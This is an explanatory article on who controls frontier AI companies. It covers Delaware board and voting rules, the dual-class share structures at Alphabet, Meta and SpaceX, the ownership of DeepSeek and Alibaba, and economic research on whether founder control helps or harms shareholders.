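# Who controls frontier AI companies: shareholder votes, founder control and private AI ventures

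## How shareholder votes become control over an AI company

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do that work. The people who run them decide how large a model to train, when to release it, which requests it must refuse and which customers may use it. Corporate law largely determines who those people are, because it sets how a company chooses its directors and what the directors may do.

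Control of a frontier AI developer includes the power to set its direction and the power to stop or replace the person who sets it. Sometimes one founder holds both powers because they run the company and control most of its votes. At other companies, the chief executive makes every large decision, but the board could quickly dismiss them.

Much depends on whether a company is listed or private. A listed company has shares that trade on a stock exchange, where anyone with the money may buy them. A private company sells shares only to investors it accepts. In December 2026 the main frontier developers stood as follows:

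- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is private, and a nonprofit foundation appoints its directors.
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, joined the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, and a trust elects most of its directors.
- Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet, a listed company.
- Meta, the listed owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds its own models.
- xAI, the maker of Grok, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose shares began trading in June 2026.
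- Microsoft, also listed, builds models of its own and owns a large stake in OpenAI.
- DeepSeek, from the Chinese city of Hangzhou, is private.
- Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group behind the Qwen models, has listings in New York and Hong Kong.

### From a share to a decision

A share usually carries a vote and a claim on the company's value and profits. The Delaware Code's *§ 212 Voting rights of stockholders* (2019) sets the default at one vote per share and lets a company depart from it in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document also called the charter. Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, though Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have moved their incorporation to Texas. The basic design is much the same across the country. Every state has an equivalent of Delaware's central rule on boards, according to Open Casebook,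 a free collection of law-school materials.

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board of directors manages the company's business, or directs the people who do, unless the charter gives that job to someone else. Shareholders elect the directors, who then normally appoint the officers, including the chief executive. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware's corporate law, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. At an AI developer, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has picked, decides whether to start an expensive training run, what tests a model must pass before release, and whether to sell it to an army.

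Shareholders of a listed company usually meet once a year, while its board can act in any week. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of directors is a quorum and a majority of those present can approve a decision, so on a board of nine, five directors can hold a meeting and three of those five can decide.

Shareholders who want a different chief executive must therefore work through the board. The holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time, with or without a reason, but a common charter term limits this power by dividing the directors into as many as three classes and having shareholders elect one class each year. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, and someone who buys most of the votes may need two annual meetings to win most of the seats. Long terms also delay the replacement of an individual director.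 In December 2026 Tesla's shareholders re-elected Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, for a term through 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

A charter can also give the holders of one class of shares the sole right to elect some directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's trust gets its power over the board this way.

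### What shareholders vote on

Shareholders generally vote each year on the election of directors, the choice of auditor, plans that pay staff in shares, executive pay, and any shareholder proposals, according to *Prepping for Proxy Season* by FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Mergers and large asset sales may come up at a special meeting, and charter changes usually need a shareholder vote too. The board normally has to act first on a merger or charter change, so shareholders can seldom start one, though they can vote it down.

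Some of these votes are not binding. If shareholders reject an executive's pay in the regular "say on pay" vote, the board may still pay it, though FINRA observes that a defeat has sometimes changed what companies do. Votes on plans to issue shares matter more, and some very large awards to founders have gone to shareholders for approval. Shareholder proposals usually fail, and because the law leaves management to the board, they tend to be requests, such as for a report on AI risks.

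Shareholders never get a binding vote on whether to release a model, how large a training run should be, or whether to weaken a safety rule. A shareholder who objects to a release can sell their shares, complain, propose a report or try to replace the directors.

Delaware's default for director elections is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes fill the seats. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* points out that a director can therefore win without a majority. If there is only one candidate per seat, a single favourable vote is enough. Some companies have directors sign resignation letters that take effect if they fail to reach a set level of support.

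Mergers are harder to approve. Musk has discussed combining Tesla with SpaceX, and in October 2026 he said the merger would need the support of half of all Tesla shares, counting those whose owners do not vote (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Tesla-SpaceX Merger Vote Would Need 50% of Shares*, 2026). Under such a rule, not voting has the same effect as voting no.

### What directors owe

Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty bars them from using their position for private gain or having the company break the law to make money.

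Courts enforce the duty of loyalty more strictly than the duty of care. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and they acted with due care and in good faith, even if the decision later looks foolish. Directors breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent. A company's charter can exempt them from paying damages for that, but not for disloyalty.

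Courts can use fiduciary duty effectively against a director who sells the company a building at twice its price, but it gives them little basis for deciding how cautious an AI developer should be. If a board holds back a finished model for six months of extra testing and a rival takes the customers, a shareholder who sues over the lost profit will probably lose. A shareholder who sues because the board released a model early and the company's reputation suffered will probably lose too, provided the release broke no law and the directors had looked at the evidence.

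Directors' duty does point towards shareholders, however, and the board of an ordinary corporation would be on weaker ground if it gave up profit purely for the public's sake. OpenAI and Anthropic have both become public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft Anthropic's arrangement as its lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's directors may weigh investors' returns together with the interests of people the company affects and its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The form widens what directors may consider but does not determine who appoints them.

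### Control with less than half

A shareholder's economic stake is the portion of the company's value and profits they own, and their voting power is the portion of the votes they can cast. The two are equal when every share carries one vote, but many technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, have separated them by giving insiders shares with extra votes. Anthropic has gone further. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the company's prospectus, the disclosure document for a share sale, describes a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits. The seven co-founders own this share through a jointly held company. Amazon and Google hold shares with a full economic claim and almost no vote.

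A small economic stake can come with most of the votes. A shareholder can also control a company with a minority of the votes, partly because many other shareholders do not vote. FINRA puts participation at around 90% for institutions such as pension funds, and at between a quarter and a third for individual investors.

In a hypothetical company, the founder holds 30% of the votes, institutions hold 40% and individuals hold 30%. The founder casts every vote, institutions cast 90% of theirs and individuals cast 30%. Out of 100 possible votes, 75 are therefore cast, and the founder already has 30 of the 38 needed for a simple majority of votes cast. Opponents would have to win more than five-sixths of the other 45 votes to beat the founder. Low turnout helps the founder in this way only if absent shares are left out of the count. In a merger vote that requires more than half of all shares,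 the founder would need more than 20 of those 45 votes, rather than 8.

Delaware's statute on conflicted deals recognises this kind of control, within limits. A person counts as a controlling stockholder if they hold a majority of the votes for directors or have the right, by contract or otherwise, to have their own nominees elected to most of the board. So does a person with at least a third of the votes and managerial authority over the business, if the two together give them power equivalent to a majority holder's. A founder and chief executive with 35% of the votes could meet this last test. The rules for controllers would not cover deals between the company and a founder with 25%, however much the directors deferred to the founder in practice.

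Formal voting power does not guarantee practical control. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that then governed OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, as it was entitled to do, but he returned within days. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing, and from employees the company could not replace. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on the board. The article treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted from its founding commitments. It seems safer to conclude only that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if the staff would leave too and the company's main supplier would hire them.

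### What changes when a company lists

A listed company must disclose a good deal about itself to the public. It publishes a prospectus before it first sells shares to the public, and each year it sends out a proxy statement with short biographies of board candidates and the pay of the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executives. Gadinis (2026), in teaching slides on AI and corporate law, says listed developers such as Alphabet and Microsoft have the same duties as an ordinary corporation and also face federal disclosure rules and scrutiny from institutional investors. Private companies have to disclose far less, and much of what the public knows about their ownership comes from leaks.

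Companies can raise money by listing their shares. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* described OpenAI's first, non-public filing for a share sale, made in June 2026, as a way to raise more cash. Investors valued the company at $852 billion at the time. By December OpenAI had moved the sale to the first half of 2027 and was still raising money privately. It was seeking at most $20 billion, down from the $30 billion it had wanted in September, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Anthropic's public offering in November raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. The companies differ, so the two sums are not directly comparable, but they suggest why a developer with enormous computing bills would accept the disclosure that listing requires.

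Listing also puts outside pressure on a company, through a daily share price and investors who can sue, but it need not give those investors power over its decisions. Anthropic's prospectus warns buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Private investors can sometimes get more power, because a company that needs a very large investment from one investor may have to offer a board seat or a veto in return.

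### Who controls the Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). He took no outside investment until 2026, and he was the largest investor in that first round. He contributed about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan from his own money, according to a source who spoke to Jiang (2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

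A second round followed, reportedly of about 105.5 billion yuan, or some $16 billion. Chinese company records show how Liang kept control. The new investors, led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, put their money into a partnership that became a shareholder of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, reports that Liang owns 99% of the company that manages this partnership, and that the same company manages the vehicle outside investors used in the first round. Tencent's stake of nearly 10% is in the partnership, so its indirect share of DeepSeek is much smaller, and it can vote that share only through the managing partner.

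State-owned capital reportedly supplied 27% of the second round, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* listed some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. On paper, that money is under the same managing partner. The share register cannot show how far Beijing could steer DeepSeek by other means.

Alibaba gives insiders control in a different way. Its articles of association let a partnership made up mostly of senior managers nominate a simple majority of the directors, and shareholders then vote on the nominees. Among the smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu have listed, while Moonshot remains private. DeepSeek may also list. It hired a finance chief in September 2026, and Yicai cited market reports that it planned to file for a Shanghai listing by the end of the year.

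## Shares with extra votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all have dual-class shares, meaning that some shares carry more votes than others. The public buys shares with one vote, or at Alphabet sometimes none, while the founders and a few other early holders keep shares with ten. A ten-vote share has the same claim on profits as an ordinary one. A founder with enough ten-vote shares can still choose the directors after the company sells a great deal of stock to pay for chips and data centres.

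### The smallest stake that gives a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares, and each of those shares has *k* votes. Everyone else owns the remaining 1 − *s*, at one vote per share. The founder's votes and the others' votes are then in the proportion *ks* to 1 − *s*, and the founder has a majority when

*ks* > 1 − *s*, which is the same as *s* > 1/(*k* + 1).

If every share has one vote, a founder needs more than half of the shares to outvote everyone else. If the founder's shares have ten votes each and all others have one, the founder needs more than one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes each, the founder needs about 4.8%. For example, in a company with 1,000 shares, a founder with 91 ten-vote shares has 910 votes, and the owners of the other 909 shares have 909.

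Above the threshold, the founder's portion of the votes, *ks*/(*ks* + 1 − *s*), rises steeply. At ten votes per share, a 15% stake gives 64% of the votes and a 25% stake gives 77%.

In real companies, other insiders usually own some ten-vote shares too, which raises the stake a founder needs. Non-voting shares lower it. If outsiders own non-voting shares that make up a fraction *c* of the total, the threshold becomes (1 − *c*)/(*k* + 1). About 45% of Alphabet's shares have no vote, which would make the threshold 5%.

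At Alphabet and SpaceX, a ten-vote share converts into a one-vote share when its owner sells it, so a rival cannot buy up the extra votes. Conversion also tends to concentrate control, because each sale by an insider reduces the total number of votes and raises the percentage held by the insiders who keep their shares.

### Alphabet

Each Class A share in Alphabet has one vote, each Class B share has ten, and Class C shares have none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, own 89% of Class B. On 6 April 2026 Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin had 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they had 52.7%, so they can decide any ordinary vote if they agree.

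Their economic stake is much smaller. In Alphabet's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026), Brin reported owning about 359.8 million Class C shares in February 2026, nearly the same number as his Class B shares. Alphabet's annual report, *Form 10-K*, lists 5,438 million Class C shares, which puts Brin's stake at about 5.9% of all shares. Because Class C shares carry no votes, he could sell all of his, halving his stake, and keep the same number of votes.

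Alphabet also pays its staff in non-voting Class C shares, which give employees a claim on profits without reducing the founders' voting power. At the 2026 annual meeting, the board asked shareholders to approve another 200 million of these shares for staff pay.

A large share sale in June 2026 illustrates how little control Alphabet's founders give up when the company raises money. Alphabet offered 25.5 million Class A shares and the same number of Class C shares, for $18 billion in all. It planned to spend some of the money on AI infrastructure, according to its *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). The sale reduced Class B's portion of the votes by a tenth of a percentage point, to 58.8%. Based on the April share count, Alphabet could issue about 780 million new Class A shares, worth some $276 billion at the June price, before Page and Brin fell to half of the votes. It could issue any number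 of Class C shares without reducing their portion of the votes.

Page and Brin's position depends more on what they do with their own stock. If they sold a tenth of their Class B shares, they would lose their joint majority. Their joint share of the vote would rise to about 56% if all the other Class B holders sold.

Some shareholders want Alphabet to end extra votes. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, published by PRI, a network of institutional investors, describes a proposal for Alphabet to move to one vote per share within seven years, or on another timetable the board can justify. Its proponents object that the founders have 52% of the votes with an economic stake of around 11%. The proposal is only a request to the board, and it would need the support of at least one founder to win a majority of all votes.

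### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg can win a majority vote of Meta's shareholders without anyone else's support. On 1 April 2026 he held 99.8% of the company's ten-vote Class B shares and 60.8% of all votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which implies that he held about 13.5% of all shares. Meta is close to the simple model, since one person has nearly all the ten-vote shares and everyone else has one vote per share. The formula gives 61% of the votes for a 13.5% stake.

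Zuckerberg could also sell nearly a third of his Meta shares before he dropped to half of the votes, if the shares he sold lost their extra votes. Alternatively, Meta could issue enough new Class A stock to increase its total number of shares by almost half before he dropped to that level.

Meta reported that 1,758 million Class A shares, about 80% of the class, were present or voted by proxy at its annual meeting on 27 May 2026, along with almost every Class B share. A proposal that won all of those Class A votes but no Class B votes would have received 34% of the total.

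The ballot included ten shareholder proposals, one of them about the dual-class structure. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* makes the case for such a proposal, again with a seven-year phase-out. Meta's board recommended voting against the 2026 proposal, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term and that independent directors look after other shareholders' interests.

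The board's first argument is plausible for a developer that spends heavily on computing years before it knows whether the spending will pay off, and researchers have tested it on other companies with founder control. The second is weaker, because all twelve directors whom Meta nominated in 2026 owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes, and he can decline to re-elect any of them a year later. This includes the eleven who counted as independent, which broadly means that they have no job at the company or other tie that would compromise their judgement.

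Another proposal asked Meta to publish voting results separately for each class of shares. The board opposed this too, saying its existing disclosures were enough. Anyone can make a fair estimate of how other shareholders voted by subtracting Zuckerberg's votes from the published totals, assuming he voted as the board recommended. Separate results would mainly save investors this calculation and make the extent of any opposition to the board harder to overlook.

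### What Musk holds at SpaceX

SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, priced its first public share sale on 11 June 2026, offering 555,555,555 Class A shares at $135 each (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The sale came to $75 billion, and the banks that ran it had a 30-day option to buy another 83.3 million shares at the same price, which would bring the total to about $86 billion.

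SpaceX named AI computing first among its intended uses of the money. Fortune (2026) reported before the sale that more than three-quarters of the proceeds were already earmarked for other purposes, including repaying debts and buying radio spectrum, which would leave less than $18 billion for the AI build-out.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus filed on 3 June, gives the most detailed account of Musk's voting power. Class A shares have one vote and Class B shares have ten. There is also a non-voting Class C, but SpaceX expected to have no Class C shares outstanding after the sale. On 1 May Musk had 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes.

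Musk's 849 million Class A shares carried 849 million votes and his 5,569 million Class B shares carried 55,691 million, giving him 56,540 million of the 66,460 million total votes. He held 6,419 million of the 12,885 million shares, or just under half.

Reporters gave lower figures in the spring. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put Musk at about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. Most of the difference comes from 1.302 billion restricted Class B shares that SpaceX has issued to Musk. He can already vote them, but they become fully his only if he and the company meet performance and other conditions. The 85.1% also includes 350 million shares that he has an option to buy, because American disclosure rules count shares a person can obtain within 60 days as already theirs.

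| What the count includes, before the June sale | Musk's part of all shares | Musk's part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Shares fully his | 42% | 80% |
| Also the restricted shares | 48% | 84% |
| Also the options | 50% | 85% |

The middle row is the best guide to Musk's power because it covers every share he can vote today. The top row is closer to his economic stake. The restricted shares carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company, and Musk can vote them now even though he might never earn them. He would still have a comfortable majority of the votes without them.

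SpaceX gave two figures for Musk's share of the votes after the sale. The ownership table gives 84.4%, which includes shares he has options to buy. The cover gives 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks used their option to buy more shares in full. It excludes Musk's options and assumes that other people own somewhat more Class B stock. The cover is the better guide to mid-June 2026, because Musk cannot vote shares that he only has an option to buy. On that basis, he had about 82% of the votes with about 46% of all shares, or about 40% excluding restricted shares.

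New share sales are unlikely to weaken Musk's control of SpaceX much. The company's charter authorises almost five times the number of Class A shares outstanding after the sale. If SpaceX issued them all and Musk bought none of the new ones, he would still have 57% of the votes.

### The right to choose most of SpaceX's board

With 82% of the votes, Musk can elect every director. SpaceX's charter also gives Class B holders, voting separately, the right to elect 51% of the board, rounded up. That is five seats on a board of eight or nine and six on a board of ten. All shareholders vote together to elect the other directors. Class B holders can remove the directors they elected at any time, with or without a reason. They can do this by written consent, so Musk does not have to call a meeting or give notice.

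A second rule protects Musk by name. Only a majority of Class B can remove him as a director, chairman of the board or chief executive. The rule does not mention his other post, chief technical officer.

The class right currently adds almost nothing to what Musk's votes already give him. It would matter if he sold most of his stock. The Class B shares he sold would become Class A shares, so he could still control the class vote by holding more Class B shares than all the other remaining holders combined. Others own between 384 million and 477 million Class B shares, depending on which of SpaceX's two share counts is right. To hold slightly more than that, he would need 3% to 4% of all the company's shares.

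Musk could therefore sell all his Class A shares and about nine-tenths of his Class B shares and still appoint most of the board, though he would then have only roughly a fifth of the votes. He would lose his majority of the total vote much earlier, when his stake fell to about 12% of all shares. That threshold is higher than 9.1% because other people also own ten-vote shares. Between those two points, outside shareholders could outvote him on most matters and elect the minority of directors that all shareholders choose, but they could not elect most of the board or dismiss him.

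The minimum would fall further if other Class B holders sold. The right to elect most of the directors lasts as long as one Class B share exists. If Musk were the last holder, he could in principle keep that right with a single share, in a company worth well over a trillion dollars whose shares sold to the public for $135 each in June.

Musk may never sell nearly that much. But the possibility matters because a common defence of founder control is that founders with a fortune at stake will be careful with the company. A founder who cuts a stake from 40% to 4% bears four cents of every dollar the company loses, down from 40 cents. SpaceX warned investors that Musk will be free to sell once the temporary restrictions after the offering end, and that he might then have less incentive to help the company succeed.

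A sunset clause, a charter term that ends extra voting rights after a set time or event, would deal with this. SpaceX describes no such clause tied to a date, to Musk's departure or to a minimum stake. His hold on the board could end in a few other ways:

- He could sell, give away or convert so many Class B shares that other people had most of the class. SpaceX warned that another holder or group could then take control of the board. No one else had as much as 5% of Class B in May 2026, so this would probably require several holders to act together.
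- He could pledge the shares for a loan or hand someone else the right to vote them. Either step turns Class B shares into Class A shares, though the charter has exceptions. Zuckerberg, by comparison, has pledged 12 million Class B shares at Meta, and they still count as Class B.
- Shareholders could amend the charter, but a change to Class B's rights needs the approval of Class B. So do certain mergers and sales of the company.

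The structure could outlast Musk, because Class B shares keep their ten votes when they pass to family members, to certain trusts and nonprofits, or under some estate plans. The rule against his removal applies only to him, but his heirs could inherit enough Class B shares to choose most of the board.

SpaceX is also a controlled company under Nasdaq rules, meaning that one holder or group has over half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, or to have fully independent committees oversee executive pay and director nominations. SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions and did not expect its pay and nominating committees to be fully independent. Outside shareholders probably lose little as a result, since Musk would elect the independent directors too, but directors with no other tie to him would find it easier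 to object to his pay or to a deal with one of his other companies.

### How a founder could lose their place

The three companies differ most in what it would take to remove someone. The last row of the table assumes that the founders keep only ten-vote shares, that any shares they sell lose their extra votes, and that other holders of ten-vote shares keep theirs.

| | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX |
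|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes in 2026 | Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3% (April) | Zuckerberg 60.8% (April) | Musk about 82% (June) |
| Removing a founder from the board | Needs the other founder and about half of everyone else's votes | Needs Zuckerberg's own votes | Needs most of Class B, which Musk holds |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board can do it | The board can do it, but Zuckerberg can then replace the board | Needs most of Class B |
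| Smallest part of all shares that keeps the founders safe | About 5.6%, between the two | About 9.1% | About 3% to 4% |

Of the three, Alphabet is the most like an ordinary company. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder and has less than 1% of the votes, so the board can replace him as any board could. All ten directors stand for election every year. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require each to win a majority of the votes present, and shareholders can remove a director with or without cause. Page and Brin are directors and employees, each paid a dollar a year. If they fell out, each could try to remove the other with help from outside shareholders, who would then have the deciding votes. As long as the two founders agree, Pichai ultimately needs their approval to keep his job, because they can change the board that employs him.

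Meta's directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but they know he could use his votes to replace them by the next annual meeting at the latest. A dismissal might still matter for a few months, because the board could use that time to halt a model's release or publish its findings. Zuckerberg would then have to overrule the board in public.

Under SpaceX's charter, the board cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive without his own vote, even if every other director votes to remove him. Hiring and firing the chief executive is normally a board's strongest power, and OpenAI's directors used it to remove Sam Altman briefly in 2023. SpaceX's directors can refuse to approve one of Musk's plans, but he can then replace most of them by written consent.

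Outside shareholders' other options are also limited. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, a shareholder or group must have held at least 3% of SpaceX's voting shares for six months, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. They must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. All shareholders other than Musk together have less than 18%, so this requires asking Musk for his support. SpaceX's bylaws set the same 3% minimum for suing directors on the company's behalf. Its charter lets Musk take some business opportunities elsewhere.

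## What research finds about founder-controlled companies

Investors who bought SpaceX shares in June 2026 got almost no say over the company. The purchase could still make sense if a company is worth more when nobody can fire its founder. Economists have tested this idea on thousands of American companies, mostly by comparing those with dual-class shares to those with one vote per share.

The main argument for founder control is that a founder often understands an unfinished project better than shareholders do and can give it time to succeed. Shareholders see the project's cost every quarter but cannot easily judge whether it will work, so they may end it too early if they can vote the founder out or accept a takeover bid. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) gives the example of Alphabet, whose founders had the votes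 to ignore analysts who pressed the company for years to cut its spending on AI and self-driving cars. The paper also argues that a controlling founder keeps watch over management. In a company with only small, scattered shareholders, a hired chief executive may answer to nobody in particular.

The same protection prevents shareholders from replacing a founder who no longer runs the company well or who uses it for private gain. A founder who has sold most of their stock also bears little of the resulting loss. Sonnenfeld and Tian, who generally defend dual-class shares, accept that the record includes spectacular failures as well as great successes, and that the structure is wrong for most companies.

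### Returns after listing

Dual-class listings used to be uncommon. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found that 37 of the 90 companies that listed in the United States in 2025 (41%) had dual-class shares, compared with 10% from 1980 to 2024. Among technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 of 31 had them.

Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, also calculated what investors earned if they bought at the end of the first day of trading and held for up to three years. He compared each new company with an established one of similar market value and a similar ratio of accounting value to market value.

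| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average return | Difference from similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | 18.6 points better |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | 2.4 points worse |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | 12.1 points worse |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | 13.8 points worse |

The gap is 21 points in technology and less than 2 points elsewhere, so extra votes do not seem to help companies in general.

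Even in technology, the extra votes may not have caused the higher returns, because companies do not get dual-class shares at random. Founders who privately expect great success have more reason to keep control, and founders whom investors badly want have the bargaining power to insist on it. This selection can produce a large gap by itself. In an invented example where extra votes have no effect, 10 of 100 new companies beat similar companies by 40 points and the other 90 trail by 5. If five of the strong companies and five of the others have dual-class shares, the dual-class group will be 17.5 points ahead on average and the rest 2.5 points behind, which is close to what Ritter found.

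Selection can work this way only if investors underestimated the strong companies on their first day, because otherwise the price would already have reflected their prospects. That is plausible for a young technology company, whose founder may know far more about it than anyone else.

Other differences between the groups matter too. In an interview for Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?*, Ritter said that companies with at least $100 million in sales before listing had roughly kept up with the market over three years. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2022) that dual-class companies tend to be larger when they list. Dual-class technology companies also tended to list more recently. By Ritter's yearly counts, nearly half of them listed between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. His comparison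 with similar companies should remove some of these effects, but probably not all.

Finally, a few big winners can raise an average a lot. In a group of 309 companies, one that gains 1,000% adds more than three percentage points to the average. An investor who bought only one or two dual-class technology companies could easily have done much worse than the average in the table.

### How the value changes with age

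Cremers and colleagues tried to match dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. They started with 8,277 American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, of which 695 had dual-class shares. For each of the 695, they looked for a single-class company in the same industry that had listed within two years of it and had between half and twice its assets. If several qualified, they took the one with the closest return on assets. They found 563 pairs.

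They then compared the two groups by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the first financial year-end after listing, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20 and their partners 2.81, a difference of 14%. That premium disappeared within about five years, and after seven to nine years the dual-class companies had a lower Q than their partners. After adjusting for size, profitability and other differences, they found a lasting discount of about 0.2 in Q. In two of three further checks, the discount appeared only from the ninth year.

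Only about half of the dual-class companies had a founder in a top job when they listed, so dual-class shares are an imperfect measure of founder control. The early premium was clearest at companies whose founder was 49 or younger and still in a top job, and these companies also lost the most value later. Companies with older founders had no significant premium.

Cremers and colleagues also found that the gap between insiders' voting power and their economic stake widened from an average of 15 percentage points at listing to 23 eight years later. By the seventh and eighth years, dual-class companies whose gap had grown had lost about 0.5 of Q relative to single-class companies. Those whose gap had not grown had lost about 0.2, a loss small enough to be due to chance. This fits the theory that founders run a company less well for other shareholders as their own stake shrinks.

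Selection could still explain part of the pattern, as the authors acknowledge. Companies that investors valued highly for some other reason may have been able to list with dual-class shares, and that reason may then have faded. Kim and Michaely (2019) offer some evidence against this in *Sticking around Too Long?*, a study of 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. In the first 12 years after listing, these companies were valued 9% higher than comparable single-class ones, and their value then fell by 10% more as they aged. The steeper fall remained when Kim and Michaely paired companies that had about the same Q at listing. Profit margins, output per worker and the pace of innovation also worsened more at the ageing dual-class companies.

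Share prices are consistent with this. When older dual-class companies announced a move to one vote per share, their shares rose 4.4% more than market movements would predict. Investors showed no clear reaction when young companies did the same. Yet Cremers and colleagues found that controllers had given up their extra votes at only 124 of 695 companies within nine years.

These averages are a rough guide to any one AI developer. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook (now Meta) in 2012, so both are well past the age at which the typical premium disappears, but Meta's shares had gained more than 1,300% by August 2026. SpaceX is harder to classify. It is newly listed, but it was founded in 2002 and Musk was 54 at the listing, so the findings about young founders do not apply to him.

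### Value to shareholders and effects on everyone else

Share returns and Tobin's Q measure what a company is worth to its owners. They reflect its effects on other people only if those effects change its profits, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. If a founder released a model that criminals used to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm, and the developer's shares might still rise. A founder who delayed a model for extra testing against investors' wishes might benefit the public but lower the share price. A valuation discount at older dual-class companies therefore does not show whether founder control is good or bad for people outside the company.

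The studies also compare founder control with control by ordinary shareholders, not with control by the public. Shareholders who could overrule a founder might use that power to demand a faster release.

### Controllers with small stakes

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, explain why a controller's decisions might get worse as their stake falls. Suppose a controller owns a fraction *a* of the company and can take an action that brings them a private benefit *B* but costs the company *L*. The controller's own part of that loss is *aL*, so they come out ahead if

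*aL* < *B*, which is the same as *L* < *B*/*a*.

If the private benefit is $100 million, a controller with 25% of the shares gains from any action that costs the company less than $400 million. With 5% of the shares, the limit is $2 billion. The limit rises faster as the stake gets smaller. A drop from 30% to 25% adds $67 million to the loss a controller would accept, while a drop from 10% to 5% adds $1 billion.

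Musk owns 40% of SpaceX, excluding restricted shares, which puts the limit at $250 million. If he owned only 4%, which could still let him choose most of the board, the limit would be $2.5 billion.

The private benefit can be something other than money. Bebchuk and Kastiel's examples include sending a business opportunity or a talented recruit to another of the controller's companies, staying on as chief executive, and choosing a strategy because it would change the world in a way the controller favours. A founder might accept a large loss to shareholders to spread a model with a particular political slant, or to keep a dangerous model off the market. The founder's calculation is the same in both cases, though the public would probably see them very differently.

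Bebchuk and Kastiel examined 122 dual-class companies in a broad index of American shares in 2017. The controller could cut their stake below 10% and keep control at more than 80% of these companies, and below 5% at more than 30% of them. They also cite research by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, who found that executive pay was higher and acquisitions that harmed shareholders were more common where the gap between insiders' voting power and their stake was wider.

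Sonnenfeld and Tian reply that a founder whose stake falls from 51% to 45% does not care less about the company. The formula largely supports this, since the limit rises only from $196 million to $222 million. The disagreement is about very small stakes. Sonnenfeld and Tian point out that controllers usually remain the largest individual shareholder and have most of their wealth in the company. A 4% stake in SpaceX was worth about $70 billion at the offering price, but the formula depends on the percentage, not the dollar value. Reputation is a better argument, because a founder who cares about it gains less from a deal that harms the company.

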